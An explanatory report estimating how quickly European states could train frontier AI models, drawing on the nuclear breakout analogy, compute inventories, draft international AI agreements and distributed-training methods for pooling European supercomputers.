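# How fast European states could reach frontier AI capability

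## What is AI breakout capacity, and what would a European state have to do?

AI breakout capacity is a state's ability to move from its present level of AI capability, or the level an agreement permits, to a more advanced one within a given time. The more advanced level is usually the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Breakout time is how long the move takes once the state decides to make it. "European states" here are the 27 members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, whether they act alone or together.

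Governments care about this number for different reasons. A government that depends on American or Chinese models may want to know how soon it could have its own. Governments negotiating a limit on AI need to know how soon a signatory could break it. Both calculations have the same parts, but the answers can differ widely.

### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from nuclear arms control, especially the long dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment. Enrichment uses centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium gas. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while a weapon needs about 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines breakout as the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The usual benchmark is 25 kilograms of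 highly enriched uranium. Breakout time doesn't include the additional time needed to turn that material into a working weapon.

Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how well they work and how much partly enriched uranium it already holds. The existing stock matters a lot because enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran held a stock at that level and its breakout time was about two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock and centrifuges, which raised the estimate to about twelve months. By May 2025, long after the deal had broken down, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated breakout time at probably less than one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

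The twelve months were meant to give other countries time to organise a response, according to Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official cited by the Congressional Research Service. A breakout time means little unless compared with the time others need to notice and act. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between the diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. Its rule, as given in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that this period should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components.

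The measure has known weaknesses. It describes capacity but not intent. Iran's breakout time fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The one-year estimate was also based on Iran using its declared plants, although US officials had long thought a secret plant more likely. And one untested bomb has little military value, so a state serious about building weapons would want several, which would take longer. A state that trained one frontier model and had no resources left to train the next would be in a similar position.

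### Accelerators, clusters and FLOP

The nearest AI counterpart of the centrifuge is the accelerator, a chip that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia. Developers connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster to work on one calculation. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They write the size of large runs in powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, where 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

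Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI counts one H100 as about three of the older A100 chips in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At that ratio, those chips amount to a little over 8,000 H100-equivalents.

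A training run's size in FLOP can also be expressed as a number of chips running for a number of days. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. A large run might achieve 40% of that, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, could roughly halve the number of chips or days needed.

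### From uranium to training runs

Writers on AI governance have borrowed the idea of breakout capacity from nuclear policy, along with its style of agreement. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into better algorithms. Member states would locate existing accelerators, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. They would use supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services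 to find hidden chips.

The ban would cover models well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit.

A cap on training runs does little by itself to lengthen breakout time. A state that lawfully uses 32,000 H100s to run existing models for its citizens would need about 90 days of computing to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run if it stopped obeying the agreement. Breakout time depends more on the chips a state has than on the size of the last model it was allowed to train, which is why the draft agreement pairs its cap with control of the hardware.

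Another approach follows the Iran deal more closely by fixing the breakout time itself. Negotiators would cap permitted models at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide so that a year might still remain to react if the estimate proved badly wrong. Limits on models and chips then become partly interchangeable, since a tighter chip limit could offset a more capable permitted model. The limits would also have to tighten whenever someone published a more efficient way to train.

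The analogy with nuclear breakout is imperfect. A good AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half. Large stocks of AI accelerators already exist and have ordinary commercial uses, while inspectors in Iran faced a country without a bomb. But advanced chips depend on a far narrower supply chain than centrifuges do, and a few companies in that chain have no competitor.

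### An open race and a broken agreement

In an open race, a European state can buy accelerators, hire researchers and announce what it is doing, so detection time is irrelevant. The leaders keep advancing, but followers can train on the leaders' outputs, adopt efficiency gains that others have proven and hire people who know the methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help.

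Under an agreement, the frontier that the state is trying to reach moves slowly or not at all. But the state may be unable to get new accelerators, little new research is published, and every visible step risks sanctions or worse. Success then depends on finishing before others detect the attempt and respond. Scher and colleagues judge that a pause by the United States alone might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. They do not name that actor, but a European state or group of states is an obvious candidate.

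### The target in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, make the strongest public models. They also have better models that they have not released, so a European state cannot see all of what it would have to match. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the most advanced system on a progress chart Anthropic published in December is for internal use.

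Developers usually keep secret how much computing it takes to train such a model. But on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also taken under 10^26 FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted.

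The largest Claude models may well be exceptions that used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Nesov assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next, larger model. These are an outsider's guesses, but they give a sensible upper range.

| Size of training run | What it corresponds to | H100s needed for 90 days |
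|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval needed above this level in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban above this level in the same draft | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models, from Kaplan | 32,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Nesov's figure for Claude Fable 5.0 | 96,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | Nesov's guess for a 2027 model | 480,000 |

The low figure is good news for a European state in an open race, but a problem for anyone designing an agreement. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need.

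It will not hold for long, because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score, C, and related it to training computing, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in score from more computing, log is the natural logarithm and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. What takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now. This estimate is very uncertain because the value of k rests on three families of Meta's Llama models that give conflicting results. The plausible range for the yearly improvement runs from none to fiftyfold.

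Today's frontier gets cheaper to reach over time, but the frontier also keeps advancing. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, of which roughly 0.3 came from better algorithms. By the same equation, the rest of the gain implies about 4.5 times more computing each year. A state with no access to new algorithms would need about 26 times more each year to keep pace. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that algorithms have lately accounted for a larger share of progress, which would make access to them even more valuable.

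AI progress has also sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

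The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing a developer needs. A developer runs many smaller experiments first, some of which fail, and it may use a larger model to generate training data or to teach a smaller one. Nesov suspects that one of the Claude models under 10^26 FLOP learned partly from a larger model, whose own training would not be included in that figure. Serving customers also takes computing. Transformer reported that a 10^27 run in early 2025 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which You thought would be irresponsible. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example of a developer that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research of all kinds. A European project without customers could use a larger share for research, but it would still need much more than 32,000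 H100s for 90 days.

### The steps, and which of them can overlap

Once a state decides to attempt a breakout, it must gather accelerators, find buildings and electricity for them, and assemble a team. The team experiments at small scale to settle the design and the data, carries out the main training run, and refines the resulting model. Refinement is a large part of the job and relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Faisal relays Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which predicted text almost equally well before refinement but afterwards scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a broad capability index.

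The state can order accelerators, secure electricity and recruit at the same time. Experiments need the team and some of the chips, but not the full cluster. The main run has to wait for everything, and refinement has to wait for a trained model, although the team can prepare its tasks earlier. Steps that run in parallel take as long as the slowest of them, while steps that follow one another add up:

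breakout time = the longest of (accelerators; power; team + experiments) + training + refinement

In a hypothetical example, a state needs six months to get accelerators, eighteen to get power, and nine to build a team and run experiments. It does these at the same time, then spends three months on training and three on refinement, so its breakout time is 24 months. Getting power three months sooner would cut that to 21 months, but getting the accelerators sooner would make no difference.

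Iran's programme followed the same rule. When the 2015 deal was concluded, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need one year to produce the uranium and one year to make the rest of the weapon. It could do both at the same time, so the total was about one year. By early 2022 producing the uranium would have taken as little as a week, but the State Department still estimated that the remaining work would take about a year, so the total had hardly changed.

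The rule counts time only from the decision to break out, so a state can do much of the work beforehand. Data centres, power lines and research teams all have lawful uses, even under an agreement that caps training. A state that already had enough of them when it decided to break out would have little left to do except train and refine its models.

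## How much AI computing power does Europe have, and what could it train?

Europe already hosts more than enough accelerators for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The lowest estimate of Europe's total for 2026 is nearly four times that number, and another estimate implies more than a million H100-equivalents. But companies own most of these chips, the chips are already in use, and no European site is nearly as large as the largest American ones.

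### Counting the chips

In the most recent count, from the research organisation RAND, *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts Europe's operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Including every project it classes as confirmed or likely, it projects that Europe will reach about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

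*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), an older study, gives more detail on how such counts are made. It identified individual machines through web searches, company announcements and existing lists, and recorded each one's chips, owner and location. A machine qualified if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, so a new machine needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. The machines in the study added up to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU, which gives the EU between 4% and 5% of the world total.

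Pilz and colleagues compared their total with chip production and sales figures and concluded that their dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. True national totals were probably five to ten times higher, which would mean 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in the EU. They trust the national shares more than the totals. But governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so if public machines make up more of Europe's stock than of America's, as seems likely, the dataset overstates Europe's share.

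The 5% figure has since become standard. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) and The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) both use it. These are probably not independent measurements. The Future Society also gives the same shares for the United States (75%) and China (15%) that Pilz and colleagues found.

The third estimate comes from the *Compute Forecast* (2026) of Europe 2031, a scenario by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and six co-authors about how Europe could lose influence as AI advances. The forecast measures electrical capacity instead of chips. Its database lists known and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, which add up to around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. World capacity would meanwhile grow from about 30 gigawatts to about 370. Europe's share would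 rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5%.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Machines they could identify; EU only | 50,000 H100-equivalents | 850,000 |
| Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | Start of 2026 | Operational capacity | 123,000 H100-equivalents | 1.4 million |
| Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | 2030 | Adds confirmed and likely projects | 3.2 million H100-equivalents | At least 19.4 million |
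| Europe 2031 | End of 2026 | Known sites of 10 megawatts or more | 2 gigawatts | No site count |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | Adds announced sites | 21 gigawatts | Roughly 250 gigawatts |

### Why the estimates disagree

To compare these figures, one has to convert gigawatts into chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's computing power supply by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and supporting equipment:

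number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Nvidia's GB200 chip draws around 1,200 watts, according to a McKinsey presentation by Schaubroeck (2026), in *Sovereign AI*. The two overheads together multiply that by about 1.74, to about 2.1 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can power about 480,000 chips. Each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt supports roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

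Real sites fall at or below that figure. The largest American data centres in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* have between 0.8 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and the older Colossus had about 0.7 million. Europe 2031's 2 gigawatts would therefore power between 1.3 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, ten to twenty times RAND's count.

Part of the difference is timing. RAND counted what was running at the start of 2026, while Europe 2031 made a forecast for the end of the year and included sites still under construction. A data centre may also have power for chips that its owner hasn't installed yet. But these factors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

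RAND's count is probably incomplete for both the United States and Europe. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). RAND's American figure is about 9% of that, yet the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's capacity. RAND therefore seems to have counted around one in eight American chips, about the same share as Pilz and colleagues. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives similarly low numbers for October 2025, with 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined.

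If RAND missed the same proportion of Europe's chips, Europe had about a million at the start of 2026. Taking 5% of Epoch AI's world total gives 750,000. Either number could plausibly grow to Europe 2031's range within a year. This reconciliation is an inference, and part of the gap remains unexplained because RAND's published summary gives the totals but not the counting rules.

A government planning a training run might still prefer RAND's lower number, because the chips researchers can identify from public records tend to be in sizeable clusters. Many of the uncounted chips may be scattered across ordinary cloud data centres.

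The forecasts are just as far apart. At today's ratios, the 21 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts would power 17 to 26 million H100-equivalents, and more with future chips, which will do more work per watt. RAND forecasts 3.2 million for 2030. Europe 2031 assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced. An earlier draft forecast 2.3 gigawatts for 2026 and just over 17 for 2031, so the team's own numbers changed by about a fifth between versions.

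According to AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), the ten largest of the 101 known projects in the database account for more than half of the planned capacity. France is forecast to have 37% of Europe's total in 2031, largely because of a SoftBank data centre and a campus for the French AI company Mistral. AI World suspects that the database may count one Dutch site twice, once under its own name and once as an EU gigafactory.

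Announced chip numbers can be unreliable too. The French company Sesterce said it would put 200,000 GPUs in a 250-megawatt site in southern France. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists 120,000, because Epoch thought the site's power could not support 200,000.

### JUPITER and the AI factories

European governments own some large supercomputers, mostly through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states that buys and runs them. The biggest, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for training. Three older EuroHPC machines, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, originally had the equivalent of four to five thousand H100s each. Switzerland's Alps, which is outside EuroHPC, has over 10,000 GH200s. Together,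 these five machines are equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s.

Scientists use EuroHPC's supercomputers for climate models, physics, medicine and much else. EuroHPC paid about half the cost of JUPITER and the German federal and state governments paid the rest, and they divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid. Researchers and companies apply for an allocation, which is usually a small part of the machine for a limited period. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation limited commercial work to a fifth of the EU's share of the time.

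A frontier training run would be far larger than a normal allocation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. JUPITER provides about 210 million a year, and EuroHPC's share is half of that, or 105 million. A single run would use two-thirds of EuroHPC's share, not counting the work before and after it. EuroHPC and Germany could agree to give one project priority, but they would have to cancel or postpone a great deal of scientific work.

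The EU has also selected 19 AI factories, centres that give firms and researchers access to an AI supercomputer and help in using it. Their size and intended users suggest a more modest role than supporting the development of frontier AI, which is what the European Commission hopes they will do (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025, *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*). According to the European think tank interface, the planned gigafactories would each have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and be four times larger than the AI factories, which puts an AI factory at around 25,000. The AI factories' main users are start-ups, small companies and researchers, who each need a small share of the computing power.

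If all 19 AI factories reached 25,000 H100-equivalents each, they would have 475,000 in total, nearly four times RAND's count for the whole of Europe in early 2026. Since public machines are the easiest to find, most of the factories must have been well below 25,000 at the time.

### What the chips could train

A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. If each H100 again achieves 40% of its 10^15 operations a second, RAND's whole European stock yields

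123,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about four times the upper bound Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The same calculation gives the time different stocks would need for the three larger runs discussed earlier.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 4 months | 1 year | 5 years |
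| Europe, RAND's count | 123,000 | 24 days | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Europe, 5% of the world total | 750,000 | 4 days | 12 days | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 3 days | 8 days | 6 weeks |

JUPITER could therefore train a model the size of most 2026 Claude models in four months if it did nothing else. With only half of the machine, the run would take eight months. Colossus 2, a single American site, has about nine times as many H100-equivalents as RAND counted in all of Europe at the start of the year.

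The two rows for Europe assume that every chip could work on the same calculation. But Andersson Lipcsey and Negele describe Europe's chips as divided among clusters that are each too small for frontier training. Combining the clusters requires distributed training, which has drawbacks and limits.

The table also leaves out experiments, failed runs and reinforcement learning. If a final run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for a third of the project's computing, the whole project would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or a full year of JUPITER. If the state also offers the model to its public services and companies, it will need more chips for as long as they use the model.

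Some existing capacity may be idle. Clusters that serve many clients often run at only 30% to 40% utilisation, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*. But a training run needs a large block of connected chips for months, and spare hours spread over hundreds of customers don't provide one. An operator would have to move or drop clients to free up such a block.

Waiting for more chips may not help Europe. RAND's forecast implies that Europe's stock will grow about 2.3-fold a year, while Pilz and colleagues found that the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If frontier runs grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^26 FLOP today, they would reach about 10^28 in three years and 4 × 10^28 in four. Europe's 3.2 million H100-equivalents in 2030 could deliver about 10^28 in 90 days, so Europe would have lost today's fourfold surplus by then. Europe would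 do better if the frontier advanced mainly through algorithms that its researchers could learn or reproduce.

### Who controls the machines

All these totals measure hosted compute, the accelerators located in Europe, whoever owns them. A breakout depends on controlled compute, which a state owns or could lawfully direct to its own training run. Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not determine who owns or uses it, since companies often own data centres abroad and rent out computing over the internet.

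Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Schaubroeck notes that such companies also dominate the options for hosting AI in Europe. The headline estimates of European compute do not separate these companies' chips from those of European firms.

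In an open race, a European government with enough money can rent chips from American cloud companies, and the chips don't have to be in Europe. But the company can refuse, or the US government can tell it to stop. In June 2026 the US used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models, days after their release. In January the House of Representatives had already passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology, including rented computing. If a European state were breaking an agreement that the United States had signed, an American cloud company would be very unlikely to rent to it and might be the first to report it.

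A government could also try to take the machines. European states have emergency powers over private property, but legislators wrote them for wars, disasters and shortages. France's Defence Code allows the cabinet to requisition goods and services to counter a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations for requisitioning property. In EU countries, the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when a state takes property in the public interest. A government that only wanted to catch up in AI would struggle to show that it faced an emergency, and the owners would probably sue.

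European states can use such powers quickly against a foreign technology company, but they risk equally quick retaliation from its home government. In September 2025, the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law on the availability of goods to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left European carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November.

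A state that took legal possession of a data centre might also find it of little use without the operator's help. The cloud company's engineers, often abroad, run the software that assigns work to the chips and control the credentials for using it. The state might have to rebuild much of that system with its own staff before it could start training. The five public machines described above don't have this problem. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could together complete 10^26 FLOP in about two months, but they are in five different countries and each already has its own users.

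### Does hosting data centres bring autonomy?

Europe 2031 argues that hosting more compute would protect Europe even if much of it were foreign-owned, because a foreign government would have something to lose by cutting off a continent that held a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. It proposes that Europe aim for 15% of world capacity by 2031. Some of the additional chips would come from American companies investing in Europe, and others would go to sovereign projects.

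Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, objects that this argument depends on assumptions the scenario doesn't state. One is that data centres would make the EU less vulnerable to American pressure even though the leading AI companies would remain in the United States. Those companies would still have the best models, and the US government could still restrict them. Weiler also asks whether a European building programme would speed up dangerous AI development, and whether access to the newest models will matter so much if others can copy them quickly.

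pmanen, a commenter on Weiler's post, goes further. The scenario warns that Europe could become an American vassal, then recommends more data centres that would use American chips and run American models under American management. pmanen thinks this would tie Europe to those companies for decades. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, also argue that Europe's dependence extends well beyond its access to the best models.

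Defenders of the scenario replied that it is a story meant to prompt action and that it deliberately focuses narrowly on preserving Europe's ability to act. They argued that Europe needs some bargaining power before it can do anything about the concentration of power that worries Weiler. One added that using American-owned AI need not be a problem if it keeps the European economy strong.

The disagreement is partly about what the computing is for. The Future Society's review of the arguments suggests that foreign-owned data centres might give Europe enough leverage to negotiate access to frontier models, while keeping sensitive data fully secure may require a high degree of European control. Training a frontier model against the wishes of the data centre owner's government would require at least as much control. Weiler's objection is therefore strongest when applied to breakout. An American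 data centre in Portugal may help Portugal bargain for access to models, but it shortens Portugal's breakout time only if the state can use the chips.

Europe 2031 predicts that if Europe had committed to the 15% target in 2026, most of the extra capacity would not start operating until 2030 or 2031, because large data centres take several years to plan and build.

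## Could European states pool their machines and act together?

European states could train a single model on machines in several countries. Researchers have done this with smaller models and lost little quality. The five public machines described above could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run this way in a little over two months, but only if they did nothing else. So far the EU has offered at most 2.5% of its supercomputing capacity to its largest AI project.

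### Why training normally needs one site

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of examples and calculate a small change to each of the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. Developers usually keep many copies of the model on different groups of chips and give each copy part of the batch. The chips must then average the changes from all the copies and apply the result to each copy before the next step can begin. A large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps, so the chips exchange data almost constantly, and one slow chip can delay all the others.

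Distance makes pooling machines harder but not impossible. In 2023 Google trained its first Gemini models across several of its own data centres, using very fast private links. Europe's supercomputers belong to different institutions, which share research networks with thousands of universities and laboratories.

### How low-communication training works

Low-communication methods let each site work alone for longer. The best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind:

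1. Every site starts with the same model and its own part of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update a shared model.
5. Every site loads the shared model and starts again.

With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site)

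where θ stands for the full set of parameters. Subtracting Δ from the starting parameters would simply average the sites' models. DiLoCo's developers got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier merges into the next one.

For example, if a model has 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 800 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, every site in ordinary training sends 800 gigabytes and receives as much back every ten seconds.

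| How often sites merge | Data each site sends in 1,000 steps | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 800 terabytes | 640 gigabits a second |
| Every 24 steps | 33 terabytes | 27 gigabits a second |
| Every 100 steps | 8 terabytes | 6.4 gigabits a second |

In ordinary training the chips wait while the data travels, so the link must be faster than the average data rate. To keep each wait to one second, the link would have to carry 6,400 gigabits a second. The problem is milder in basic DiLoCo, which sends nothing for many steps and then 800 gigabytes at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and merges them at different times while training continues.

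*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for sites to keep pace with one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for the others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

None of these versions can use thousands of scattered chips, because each site has to be large enough to train a full copy of the model.

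### How well it has worked so far

Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using eight separate groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventionally trained model. They also simulated training on 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Training with eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a version of conventional training that could drop broken chips and continue.

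Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. The largest openly documented run of this kind was probably that of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet.

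The time lost to communication has also been modest. In an earlier test across three countries, Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, kept its chips busy 90% to 95% of the time. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes a looser way of merging, says that DiLoCo's merges still need a lot of bandwidth and that slow or failing machines easily disrupt them.

All these runs were far smaller than frontier runs. Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10^23, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a test near frontier size. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread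 across sites, because most of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which each site can do separately.

European researchers made a start in 2024, when a team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model jointly on Leonardo in Italy and Karolina in Czechia (StreamFlow's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning*, 2024). EuroHPC then awarded computing time for larger attempts. It gave 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo from August 2025 for a 27-billion-parameter model (EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models*), and 800,000 on LUMI from November for a 32-billion-parameter model (EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept*). A node is one server with several accelerators, so the LUMI award equals about 370 servers running non-stop for three months.

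### What pooling would solve

In July 2026 Andersson Lipcsey and Negele concluded that distributed training would substantially ease two of Europe's three bottlenecks, power and political coordination. It would also let Europe combine the chips it has, but it would not end the chip shortage, which is the third bottleneck.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes power easier to secure, because utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one that needs several gigawatts. Developers can also apply for several grid connections at once, in different national queues. If a data centre can pause or slow its part of the run when electricity demand is high, the grid can serve more customers with the same equipment.

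The political advantage is that more countries can host part of the project. Silicon Continent, a publication on European economic policy, explains why this matters by comparing the EU with the United States. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than the next six American regions combined, receives about ten dollars in tax for every dollar it spends on services for them. Other American states also benefit through federal taxes. But the EU's budget is only slightly more than 1% of its GDP, so a member state gains little from a data centre in another country and prefers to have its own. Governments split up the planned European Institute of Technology for the same reason.

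Silicon Continent treats this scattering as waste, and for most purposes it is, because some sites end up where electricity is expensive and each needs its own staff. Distributed training makes the compromise less wasteful by letting the sites work on one model.

The benefits for power come mainly from new sites, so they would take years to arrive. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele therefore recommend preparing by surveying spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, drawing up a list of pre-approved sites, and clarifying the rules on moving training data between EU countries. A state that wanted a model within months would have to use machines that are already running.

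### EuroMesh and the machines Europe already owns

EuroMesh, a model that a developer posted on GitHub in June 2026, compares pooling Europe's public machines with waiting for a new one-gigawatt site. The result depends heavily on how much machine time the owners would give up and how well different machines work together.

The table below tests the first assumption by showing how long a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at 40% of peak speed. When several sites take part, the speed is reduced by another 10%, in line with Prime Intellect's result.

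| Machines | H100-equivalents | All of their time | A fifth | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER alone | 24,000 | 4 months | 20 months | 13 years |
| With LUMI and Leonardo | 33,000 | 3 months | 16 months | 11 years |
| With MareNostrum 5 | 37,500 | 3 months | 14 months | 9 years |
| With Switzerland's Alps | 48,000 | 2 months | 11 months | 7 years |

The share of the machines' time that is used matters more than the number of machines. Using all five machines instead of JUPITER alone roughly halves how long the work takes, while using all of their time instead of a fifth of it makes the work five times faster.

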